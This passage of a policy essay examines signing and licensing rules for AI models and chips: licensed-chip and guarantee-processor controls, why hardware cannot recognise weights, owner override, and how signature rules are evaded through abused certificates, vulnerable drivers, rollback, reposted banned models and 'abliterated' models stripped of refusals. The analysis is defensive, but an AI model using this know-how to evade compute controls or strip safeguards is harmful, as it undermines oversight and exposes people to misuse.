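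No law in the EU, the UK or the US appears to require a loader, hub or cloud to refuse unsigned models.

### Companies that a law could reach

Legislators who wanted such a rule would have to choose who carries it out. Loader libraries are a poor choice, because contributors in many countries write them and any user can edit them. The table compares four kinds of company that would be easier to hold responsible.

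| Who must enforce the rule | What a law could require | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | Verify an accepted signature on every upload | Hubs abroad, file-sharing links, copies people have saved |
| Cloud providers | Check models in managed services, and ban unsigned models in rental contracts | Activity inside rented virtual machines, clouds abroad, companies' own servers |
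| Makers of phones and other closed devices | Refuse apps that load unsigned weights | Most PCs and servers, and models that run inside web pages |
| Makers of AI chips | Sell only chips that require a licence to run | Chips already sold, ordinary processors, chips from makers beyond the law's reach |

A rule for hubs would be the easiest to apply, because a few companies could enforce it across millions of models. It would protect people who want genuine files but would hardly restrict anyone else, since they could download an identical copy of a model such as Granite from a foreign website.

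Cloud providers at least know who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained very large models. The proposal covered customers and large training runs because cloud providers can observe them, but providers can't readily see which weights a customer has loaded on a rented machine.

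When a law requires manufacturers to control what software their customers run, they may block more than the law requires, as happened with routers. US rules from 2014 required makers of some Wi-Fi routers to stop users from changing the radio settings in ways that could cause interference. TP-Link responded by blocking all outside software on its American routers, which was simpler than protecting just the radio. In a 2016 settlement with the Federal Communications Commission, the company agreed to work on allowing outside software again. A phone maker that could be fined for letting unsigned models run would have the same incentive to block too much.

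Chip makers are the only companies in the table whose products people need to run both self-hosted and foreign copies. Very few companies design the most powerful AI chips. This is why most proposals for strict control over AI computing focus on hardware.

### How a licensed chip would work

The simplest of these proposals is offline licensing, in which an AI chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains permission. It would work like this:

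1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and stores the regulator's public key in it.
2. The owner applies to the regulator and explains who will use the chip and for what.
3. If the regulator agrees, it signs a licence for that particular chip. The licence allows a fixed amount of computing, or a period of use.
4. The owner copies the licence to the chip, which needs no internet connection. The chip checks the signature, its own identity, and that nobody has used this licence on it before.
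5. The chip counts its work and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out.

In 2024 James Petrie described a version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The chip must accept only signed firmware, prevent the owner from reinstalling an older version, and have protected memory for the count. Petrie concluded from public documents that NVIDIA's H100 already had these features. Someone with the chip in a laboratory might still defeat the scheme, but doing this to thousands of chips would be expensive.

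The signature in this scheme covers a permission to compute, not a model, so an owner with a valid licence can run any weights.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, which adds a second processor, the guarantee processor, beside the AI chip to monitor what goes in and out. Both are inside an enclosure that detects tampering and can disable the device. The parties involved, perhaps two governments and a company, first agree on a set of rules and install it as a signed update. The guarantee processor then checks each job against the rules, and can block the job or let it run and issue signed evidence that it complied. The design is meant to be open source so every party can inspect it.

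One of those rules could, in principle, be that weights must match a signed manifest.

### Why a chip can't easily recognise a model

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Some of these tables are the model's weights, which the loader has often rearranged before the chip receives them. A large model may also be split across many chips, so that no single chip holds all of it.

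A list of forbidden digests would be nearly useless. Part of a typical model takes a list of numbers *x* and calculates

*y* = *B* · *f*(*A* · *x*)

where *A* and *B* are tables of weights and *f* applies the same simple function to each number separately. If the owner shuffles the rows of *A* and shuffles the columns of *B* in the same order, the result *y* is unchanged, apart from tiny rounding differences. The digest changes completely. If *A* has 4,096 rows, the number of possible orders has more than 13,000 digits, and each order produces a model that behaves the same.

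A list of approved digests would reject all these shuffled copies. But then the chip would have to distinguish weights from other tables. It also multiplies tables for weather forecasts, image processing and a model's own intermediate results, which are new every time, so nobody could have signed them in advance. An owner could present unsigned weights as any of these.

The chip would therefore have to rely on software. Like the hospital scanner, it could be built to run only approved programs, each of which checks the weights before using them. This would work only if none of the approved programs let users write their own calculations, which rules out PyTorch in its ordinary form.

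In 2021, NVIDIA sold graphics cards that were supposed to detect a much simpler kind of work, mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and run it at about half speed so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver without the limit, and by May 2022 mining software could restore full speed. AI models vary far more than Ethereum mining, which used one published algorithm, and they share their basic arithmetic with much other work.

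It is easier for a chip to count its operations and the data it exchanges with other chips than to recognise which model it is running. Those counts are useful for limiting the training of very large models. Running a finished model takes far less computing, so a limit high enough for ordinary business would also be high enough to run an unsigned model.

### Where the hardware proposals stand

No major manufacturer appears to sell AI chips that enforce either scheme. The best-known related US bill, the Chip Security Act, is much less demanding. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report diverted chips. It wouldn't require chips to check what they run. Congress left the bill out of the 2026 defence law, and it doesn't appear to have passed since.

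NVIDIA argued in August 2025 against building back doors or "kill switches" into chips, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. The warning fits offline licensing better than location checks, because whoever steals the regulator's private key can license any chip, and a regulator that stops issuing licences can shut down a data centre in another country.

### The case for a binding rule

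The argument for overruling owners is that a dangerous model puts people at risk who didn't choose to run it. Gatekeeper can let Mac users decide for themselves because a malicious app mostly harms the person who opened it. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the user couldn't consent on behalf of the victims. Under a signature rule, an accredited laboratory would test models and an authority would sign only those that passed, which would give society a way to stop a dangerous one.

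Supporters can also accept that some people would evade the rule. The largest models need expensive chips in quantities that are hard to hide, so a rule for data-centre chips could cover the most capable models without applying to laptops. Even a delay could be useful if it gave hospitals or software companies time to prepare.

How well the rule works depends on whether the dangerous ability stays confined to large models. Compression already cuts a model to less than a third of its original size, and developers keep making small models more capable. The rule also loses most of its value once any country allows the release of an equally capable model. The EU's code reflects this problem in its own security measures, which exempt models less capable than a public one.

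### Owner override

The most developed alternative comes from Seth Schoen, who wrote about trusted computing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in 2003. Computer makers were then planning to add hardware for remote attestation to ordinary PCs. Schoen accepted that owners benefit from knowing whether somebody has altered their software, but objected to letting outsiders use the same evidence against the owner. For instance, a website could refuse any visitor who doesn't use an approved browser.

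Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner who is physically at the machine make it produce an attestation describing any software the owner chooses, even if the description is false. An attacker who broke in over the network couldn't do this, so the owner could still detect tampering. Outsiders could no longer enforce rules on the owner, because they couldn't tell a true attestation from a false one.

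For model signatures, this would preserve nearly everything a protective rule needs. A hospital could still discover that an intruder had replaced its diagnostic model, but a regulator could not rely on proof from the hospital's machines that they run only licensed models.

Owner override has a drawback when others need protection from the owner. Apple owns the servers in Private Cloud Compute, and iPhones rely on attestation to check that Apple's staff haven't altered them. If Apple could make a server report false information about its software, users would again have to take Apple's word that it was unaltered. A milder rule would let owners turn enforcement off but have the hardware report truthfully when they had. The owner could then run anything, and others could decide whether to deal with that machine. For a personal computer, this seems a better compromise than enforcement the owner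 can't turn off, though it would allow the exclusion that worried Schoen.

### Research and the power to refuse

Open research would suffer under a binding rule even if the authority were fair. Researchers who study how models work often change weights hundreds of times a day, and each change produces an unsigned file. The authority could let laboratories sign their own experiments, but then it would have to decide who counts as a laboratory. The UK code and the ETSI standard can exempt academic research in a single sentence because neither is meant to stop anyone. If a binding rule had the same exemption, people trying to evade the rule would claim it.

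The authority might also be unfair. Whoever holds the trust root can refuse a model for reasons unrelated to danger, such as its politics or its maker's nationality. Politics is already a factor in US purchasing policy. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only AI that is "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", as WilmerHale notes. That order covers only the government's own purchases, but officials who controlled the list of accepted signers could apply a similar test to the models everyone else runs. A company that held the trust root could likewise refuse models for commercial reasons, which would be a particular concern if NVIDIA, which makes the chips, also comes to own the largest hub.

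The EU has already legislated on a trust root for websites, with a 2024 law that requires web browsers to recognise certificates from issuers that national authorities have approved. Hundreds of security researchers had objected, warning that a government could use a compliant issuer to impersonate websites and read people's traffic. The final text lets browser makers take precautions when they have security concerns about a certificate. That dispute was over which signatures software must accept, but a binding rule for models would also let the authority invalidate every other signature.

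## How rules against unsigned files are evaded

Any regulator or company that decided which model signatures count would face attempts to evade the rule, as Microsoft and Apple have for years. An attacker can obtain a signature that the check accepts, or misuse a properly signed file that has a flaw. In both cases the check works as designed, but the trust root has approved something it shouldn't have. An attacker can also persuade the user to turn the check off, or deliver the file by a route that has no check. Someone who controls the machine could also, for example, edit the loader or swap the files after the check.

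### Malware with a valid signature

A certificate authority is supposed to confirm a developer's identity before issuing a certificate for signing Windows software. If the developer signs malware, the authority should revoke (publicly cancel) the certificate. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million signed malicious files, most of them from after 2017. About 1.9 million had certificates from authorities that Windows trusts. Most of these were unwanted programs such as adware, but 228,206 were outright malware, which attackers had signed with 11,797 certificates.

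Attackers get certificates by stealing a real developer's private key, posing as an existing company or inventing one. Some collect several under nearly identical names, for example by replacing a capital I with a lowercase l. Sectigo, a large certificate authority, revoked one attacker's first two certificates, then issued that attacker 16 more under fake identities. It eventually revoked seven of the 16.

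Authorities had revoked only 17.56 percent of the certificates used to sign malware, and they could no longer revoke many of the others. For Windows, an authority is supposed to sign its list of revoked certificates with the same key it used to issue them, but it may have to destroy that key once the key's own certificate expires. The malware's signature can stay valid indefinitely, because a timestamp shows that the malware was signed while its certificate was current. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates met these conditions, and they call them "ghost certificates".

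Apple issues certificates to Mac developers and scans the apps it notarises, but attackers have got past both steps. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025) describes a notarised version of MacSync Stealer, which steals data from Macs. The app contained little more than a downloader. When opened, it fetched a script from a server, removed the quarantine mark and ran the script. Apple's scan couldn't have caught the script because it wasn't in the app. Apple revoked the certificate after Xhaflaire's employer, the security company Jamf, reported it. In July 2026, *New CrashStealer malware targets macOS users discovered* described another notarised Mac app that downloaded its malicious part later.

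A signed model could download unsigned code if its configuration file pointed to another repository, as a flaw in Transformers once allowed. Weights alone can't download anything, but a model can pass a test at full precision and misbehave after its weights are compressed.

There appear to be no public reports of a stolen model-signing key, which is unsurprising when so few developers sign their models. But attackers have misused hub accounts, as with the fake Llama and the misleading organisation account. If the hub had signed models automatically, both would have had valid signatures.

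A hub signature would also be cheaper to get than a Windows certificate. Zhao and colleagues give DigiCert's price for a one-year certificate as $539. Barysevich (2018) found black-market prices from $299 to $1,599. A hub account costs nothing, so unless the hub verifies identities, an attacker can open another one after each ban.

### Signed drivers with known flaws

Attackers with administrator rights on a PC can't load a driver they wrote themselves into the Windows kernel. But they can install a genuine driver from a reputable company, which Windows loads because its signature is valid, and then exploit a flaw in it. Ransomware gangs do this to shut down security software before they encrypt a victim's files.

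In March 2026, ESET's *EDR killers explained* counted almost 90 tools for disabling security software. Between them, 54 of these tools exploited 35 flawed drivers. Attackers have many more to choose from. LOLDrivers, a public catalogue of vulnerable and malicious drivers, had 713 entries in November 2026. *Unveiling BYOVD threats* (2026) examined 8,779 malware samples that loaded 773 different signed drivers and found seven vulnerable drivers that nobody had reported before.

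Huntress, a security company, investigated a February 2026 break-in in which the attacker used a driver from EnCase, a program for forensic investigators. The driver's certificate had expired in 2010, and the authority that issued it had later revoked it. Windows accepted the driver anyway. The signature was timestamped before the expiry date, and the kernel doesn't check revocation lists, partly because drivers load before the computer has a network connection. Once a second, the attacker's program used the driver to look for 59 security processes and shut down any it found. Huntress stopped the attack before any ransomware ran.

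Microsoft's remedy is a blocklist of drivers that Windows should refuse even if their signatures are valid. According to Microsoft, the list has been on by default since the 2022 update to Windows 11, though users can turn it off. It normally changes once or twice a year, with optional updates in between. Microsoft leaves some known vulnerable drivers off the version it sends to PCs because blocking them would break software that people use.

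Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* describes an update that blocked one flawed driver and could cause some backup programs to fail when opening disk images. The flaw's catalogue number dates from 2023, so attackers may have had well over two years to use the driver before it was blocked.

Symantec's *The BYOVD Epidemic* adds that when defenders block one driver, attackers switch to another. Symantec has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells an alternative to blocking that monitors what programs do with drivers, but ESET also found the same tools switching between drivers.

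The policy that Waxman announced in March 2026 goes further by withdrawing trust from a whole class of old signatures at once. Where the policy is in force, it should stop the EnCase driver unless Microsoft has listed that driver as an exception. It doesn't block flawed drivers that Microsoft itself signed.

### Old model versions and rollback

A signed model can also turn out to have a defect. Suppose a company signs version 1 of its coding assistant in March, learns in June that someone poisoned the training data, and signs a corrected version 2. The signature on version 1 is still valid because neither the files nor the company's identity has changed. An attacker who controls the storage can carry out a rollback attack by presenting version 1 as the current model, and a user who checks only the signer's name will accept it.

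A company can prevent rollback on its own cluster by specifying the exact digest it expects, as Kliukovkin proposes for KServe. But somebody has to update that digest after every correction, and until then the cluster will keep loading the previous version.

The Update Framework, an open design for distributing software updates, has the developer sign a statement of which files are current. In simplified form, it works like this:

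1. The developer signs a numbered list of the files it currently offers, with their digests. Each new list has a higher number.
2. A second key signs a short notice that identifies the latest list. The notice expires quickly, perhaps after a day, so a server keeps issuing new ones.
3. The user's software fetches the notice and rejects it if it has expired, or if its number is lower than one the software has already seen.
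4. The software fetches the list and accepts a model only if the model's digest is on it.

In June, the company would publish list 2 without version 1. If an attacker sends the old list to someone who has already received list 2, that person's software rejects it at step 3. A new user's software has no earlier number to compare, but the old notice expires within a day, so the attacker can't deceive that user for long. The developer can keep the key for the main list offline, so a thief who breaks into the server and steals the key for notices still can't add a malicious model to the list.

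Sigstore distributes its own trust root this way. An OMS signature alone doesn't show whether a model is current, so a hub or developer would have to add such a list.

Models would complicate the lists in two ways. Researchers need old versions to repeat experiments, so a developer should remove only the defective ones. Volunteers may also have made and signed compressed copies of version 1, which the company can't remove from the volunteers' lists. If each volunteer's signed statement includes the digest of the original, the user's software could at least check whether the company has withdrawn that version.

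No documented attack on a signed model appears to have used rollback, but it is reasonable to infer the danger from ordinary software. The danger will grow if more developers sign models and later find defects in them.

### Getting the user to switch off the check

Malware doesn't need a valid signature if the user will run it without one. Zhao and colleagues' collection includes 1,287,115 malicious files with invalid signatures. Attackers had copied many of these signatures from other software. Windows normally displays an "Unknown developer" warning for such files. Presumably some victims ignored the warning, or used PCs that never displayed it.

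On Macs, earlier versions of MacSync relied on victims dragging a script into Terminal, the window for typing commands, or pasting a command there. Gatekeeper checks apps when people open them, so it doesn't check pasted commands. SecurityWeek reports that most Mac malware of this type relies on similar tricks. Even the notarised version came with instructions to right-click the app and choose "Open", an old way of overriding Gatekeeper. It didn't need the override, so its makers may have been reusing their usual instructions.

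Popular loaders don't check signatures by default, so attackers have had no reason to persuade users to skip the check. But they have used models to persuade people to run malware, as the account Mir2k did with its altered chat template. The trick is the same as with the pasted Mac command, except that the user would receive the command from a model they had chosen to run.

An overly strict signature rule could make it easier for attackers to persuade users to disable signature checks. A compressed copy of a model never matches the original developer's signature, so if loaders accepted only that signature, every honest volunteer who shares compressed copies would have to tell users to turn the check off. An attacker could then give the same instruction without raising suspicion. Loaders could avoid this by also accepting signatures from repackagers each user trusts, which would keep warnings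 rare enough for people to take seriously.

### Where Civitai's banned models went

If a file never passes through the check, no one has to sign it or trick a user into accepting it. Sideloaded Android apps avoid the check this way, and Google found far more malware among them than in its own store. People can share models through file-sharing links, personal websites or other hubs, and, as happened with Civitai, users can move them quickly after a ban.

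In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image and video models, banned models that recreate real people, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported. It did so under pressure from payment processors and new laws. Many people had used these models to make sexual images of women without their consent. Civitai waited briefly before removing the models, and users organised to copy them.

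By July, Hugging Face hosted copies of more than 5,000 AI models of real people that Civitai had deleted, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 in all, so about a tenth were known to have been copied. The uploaders gave the copies generic names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could find them by searching for the deleted model's name, old address or SHA-256 digest. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's report.

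Some of this activity may also have moved to 4chan, an anonymous message board. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of models and related tools there about two months after Civitai's ban, though the timing alone doesn't prove the ban caused it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a 4chan board where people request and post fake sexual images of real people. Over 41 days in early 2026, it found users sharing models fine-tuned for this purpose, most of which depicted female celebrities. Such models were difficult to remove permanently from the internet.

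Similar bans have moved images, as well as models, to other sites. After MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025, sharing and requests increased on other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found this by comparing those sites' deepfake sections with their other sections (*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, 2026).

Civitai's ban still made the models harder to find. Someone browsing Hugging Face would have seen only a generic name, and would have had to know about the separate website to learn what the model did. As a first step, Hugging Face could easily have used the published digests to refuse exact copies, but an uploader could get around this by changing one byte. A signature requirement would have done even less, since the uploaders could have signed the copies with their own keys.

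### Models with their safeguards removed

Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, such as writing malware. Other people then alter the weights so that it no longer refuses and publish the result as "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with such labels in July 2026 and that many were still there in November.

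Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. In early October it took down one model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up others with similar descriptions, including some from the same creator. It didn't explain the difference to Stokel-Walker. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards, says it just "turns a model into an answering machine". Hugging Face doesn't seem to have decided whether to ban these models, so they haven't evaded a ban.

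Hugging Face would have difficulty removing uncensored models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Heretic automated much of the work of making them, and the number of new originals rose from about 89 per month before its release to about 338 per month afterwards. Hugging Face also has no control over copies on Ollama.

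10a Labs conclude that deleting one repository removes only one copy of a model. Their figures suggest that Hugging Face could remove many copies at once by removing a few accounts. Three accounts published 52 percent of the compressed copies, and one of them, which had 936, has since disappeared from the site along with its models. But anyone with the original can make another compressed copy, so Hugging Face would also have to remove the originals and keep watching for new uploads.

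People who want a model without refusals usually don't need to make one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) studied ten base models and found that versions without refusals were already public for nine. Its author released altered versions of the tenth behind a form that records who requests the weights and approves everyone automatically.

### When signing is still worth the trouble

Because attackers can evade signatures in many ways, critics can argue that signing mostly burdens honest developers. Supporters reply that it makes attacks harder and lets someone withdraw approval once an attack is discovered.

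The Windows record gives some support to the argument about cost. Attackers increasingly abused real certificates after 2012. Zhao and colleagues found four times as many files signed with abused certificates from 2017 to 2023 as from the seven years before. Attackers would hardly have bothered if unsigned malware worked just as well. ESET says rootkits, which are malicious kernel programs, flourished before Microsoft enforced driver signing and are now rare. But attackers need to pay only for the cheapest way around the rule. Code for exploiting flawed drivers is free online, and finished tools sell for hundreds or thousands of dollars, which a ransomware gang can easily afford.

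Revocation works only if somebody notices the abuse, the authority acts on it and users' machines receive the revocation. Apple acted once Jamf reported MacSync, whereas the Windows authorities left most abused certificates in force. Stolen keys are difficult to deal with because about 78 percent of stolen certificates continued to sign legitimate software, which revocation could break. An authority can limit the revocation to signatures made after a certain date, but of the 1,354 revoked certificates that Zhao and colleagues checked, 322 had a date set too late, which left 2,792 malicious files valid.

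Sigstore's single-use keys and public log would make it easier to revoke false signatures on models, because a developer whose login was stolen could find those signatures and reject only them. Somebody would still have to publish the rejected digests, and loaders would have to check files against them, which no widely used loader appears to do.

Signing is worthwhile against tampering with a known developer's model, provided users know whose signature to expect. It does much less against a stranger who uploads a malicious model under a new name, because any hub that accepts self-made identities will accept the stranger's too. Revocation can then limit the number of later victims, but it doesn't protect the first ones.

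As critics say, signatures won't stop people who deliberately seek out a model with its safeguards removed. They know the original developer didn't approve it, and they can ignore a revoked signature as easily as a missing one. But a company can use signatures to keep such models off its own servers. If its cluster accepts Granite only with IBM's signature, an altered copy will fail the check no matter how many sites offer it.
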